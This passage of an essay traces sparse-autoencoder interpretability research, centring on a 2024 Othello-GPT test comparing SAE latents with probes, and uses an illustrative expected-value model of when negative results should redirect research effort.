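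In March 2024, Aizi trained a version of Othello-GPT with 25 million parameters and an SAE with 1,024 latents, then checked the SAE against a list of 180 features. The list had three features for each square of the board except the four in the centre, which the probes read less well. A feature counted as found if a single latent could detect it with an AUC above 0.9, and 9 of the 180 met that threshold.

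All nine were for empty squares, which are the easiest to detect because a square is filled as soon as its name appears in the list of moves. Telling whose disc is on a square is harder, since discs change colour during the game. Readers suggested using an earlier layer and separate weights for the encoder and decoder, and these changes raised the total to 33.

One could object to the result because Aizi's model got 5% of its move predictions wrong, compared with 0.01% for the original Othello-GPT, and because the SAE may have needed more training. But another group had trained SAEs on the original model and reported very similar results, so the model's quality was probably not the main problem.

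A more basic objection was that researchers don't choose which concepts a model uses. In its later layers, Othello-GPT mostly needs information about which moves are legal, and the state of each square may matter less. One latent responded when five squares in a row were all white, a sensible feature that was not on the list. A reader also pointed out that the L1 penalty favours latents for combinations of squares, and Till made a similar argument about combinations of features at around the same time.

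Aizi accepted that the model might have other concepts, but thought this was part of the problem. If a model contains both familiar and unfamiliar concepts, an SAE could return many interpretable latents and still miss the concepts people need. The DeepMind team faced much the same difficulty a year later, when it looked for harmful intent.

Later work did not settle the dispute. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) also compared SAEs with linear probes on Othello-GPT and favored SAEs. It found that SAEs gave a more robust picture of how features combine, while probes mainly detected features useful for classification.

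Tests like this did not require a large laboratory. Students on a 2023 deep-learning course at MIT had already applied SAEs to Othello-GPT in *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*. But Aizi still saw a lot of promise in SAEs after his result, and he hoped nobody would take his study as a reason to abandon them. Most of his readers responded by suggesting better ways to train the SAE or run the test.

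### When a cheap test changes the plan

A small calculation shows why a discouraging test can be worth running and still change nothing. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that in late 2023 a team is deciding what to research. A month of work on SAEs is worth 10 if they transform interpretability and 0.5 if they turn out to be an ordinary tool. A month on other research is worth 2. The team thinks SAEs have a 30% chance of being transformative, so a month on them is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 3.35 on average. It should work on SAEs, even though it thinks they will probably be an ordinary tool. SAEs remain the better choice as long as their chance of being transformative is above about 16%.

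Suppose the team can spend two months comparing a small SAE with a linear probe. A transformative method would fail this test 20% of the time, and an ordinary one 70% of the time. The overall chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55. If the SAE fails, the probability that SAEs are transformative falls from 30% to 0.06/0.55, or about 11%. A month on SAEs is then worth 1.54, and the team should switch to other research. If the SAE passes, the team continues with more confidence. The test raises the expected value of the team's time from 335 to about 353, after allowing for both results and the two months spent.

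The Othello study was a less decisive test because people could reasonably dispute what its result meant. Suppose a transformative method would fail such a test 50% of the time and an ordinary one 80% of the time.

| Evidence | Chance that SAEs are transformative | Value of a month on SAEs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 30% | 3.35 | SAEs |
| One clear failure | 11% | 1.54 | Other research |
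| One disputed failure | 21% | 2.51 | SAEs |
| Two disputed failures | 14% | 1.86 | Other research |

After one disputed failure, the team is right to carry on, roughly as people did after the Othello study. After a second, it should switch, much as Smith and colleagues changed direction after several negative results rather than one. The last row assumes that the two tests are independent. Tests on similar SAEs may fail for the same reason, and then a second failure adds less evidence.

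The team's initial confidence matters as much as the quality of the test. If the team starts out more than about 40% confident that SAEs will succeed, SAEs remain the better choice even after they clearly fail the test. That starting figure is hard to judge in hindsight, because anyone who picks 30% today knows that SAEs disappointed. Fischhoff found that knowing an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Correcting for that would lower a 70% chance of disappointment to about 54%, and a team that started with the remaining 46% chance of success would have continued with SAEs even after they failed the clear test. The correction is crude, but it shows that the answer is sensitive to the starting estimate.

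The example also gives every month of work on SAEs the same value, which makes the choice all or nothing. But the tenth team to work on SAEs probably adds less than the first, so a clear failure in late 2023 would more likely have reduced the number of people working on them than ended the research.

### Was too much of the field working on SAEs?

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. They were judging how researchers should divide their time after the negative results, so someone can agree with them and still think the original bet was reasonable. In the discussion of their post, someone who had worked on the project's early experiments said SAEs were still underperforming relative to the field's investment. Nanda thought most of the good applications were in discovery and generating hypotheses. He leaned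 towards making this the field's central focus, but saw good arguments on both sides.

A reader of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* similarly complained that "too many eggs are falling in the same basket". The reader was glad many people were testing the best current methods, but thought too few were looking for new theories of how networks work. This can happen even if every team chooses sensibly. In the calculation above, each team would pick SAEs, even though a second team could wait for the first team's results to learn whether they work.

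If one team had read the older literature and decided to hold back, the others would probably have gone ahead. Sharkey estimated that Conjecture's report sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months. Anthropic was already working on the same method, so even a successful demonstration changed the timetable only a little.

A shared test could have had more influence, because every group would have had to explain its score. Researchers later built one from chess and Othello positions to compare SAE designs. When Smith and colleagues planned their own experiment, they similarly expected that even if the SAEs lost, people could use the task to measure whether later ones were better.
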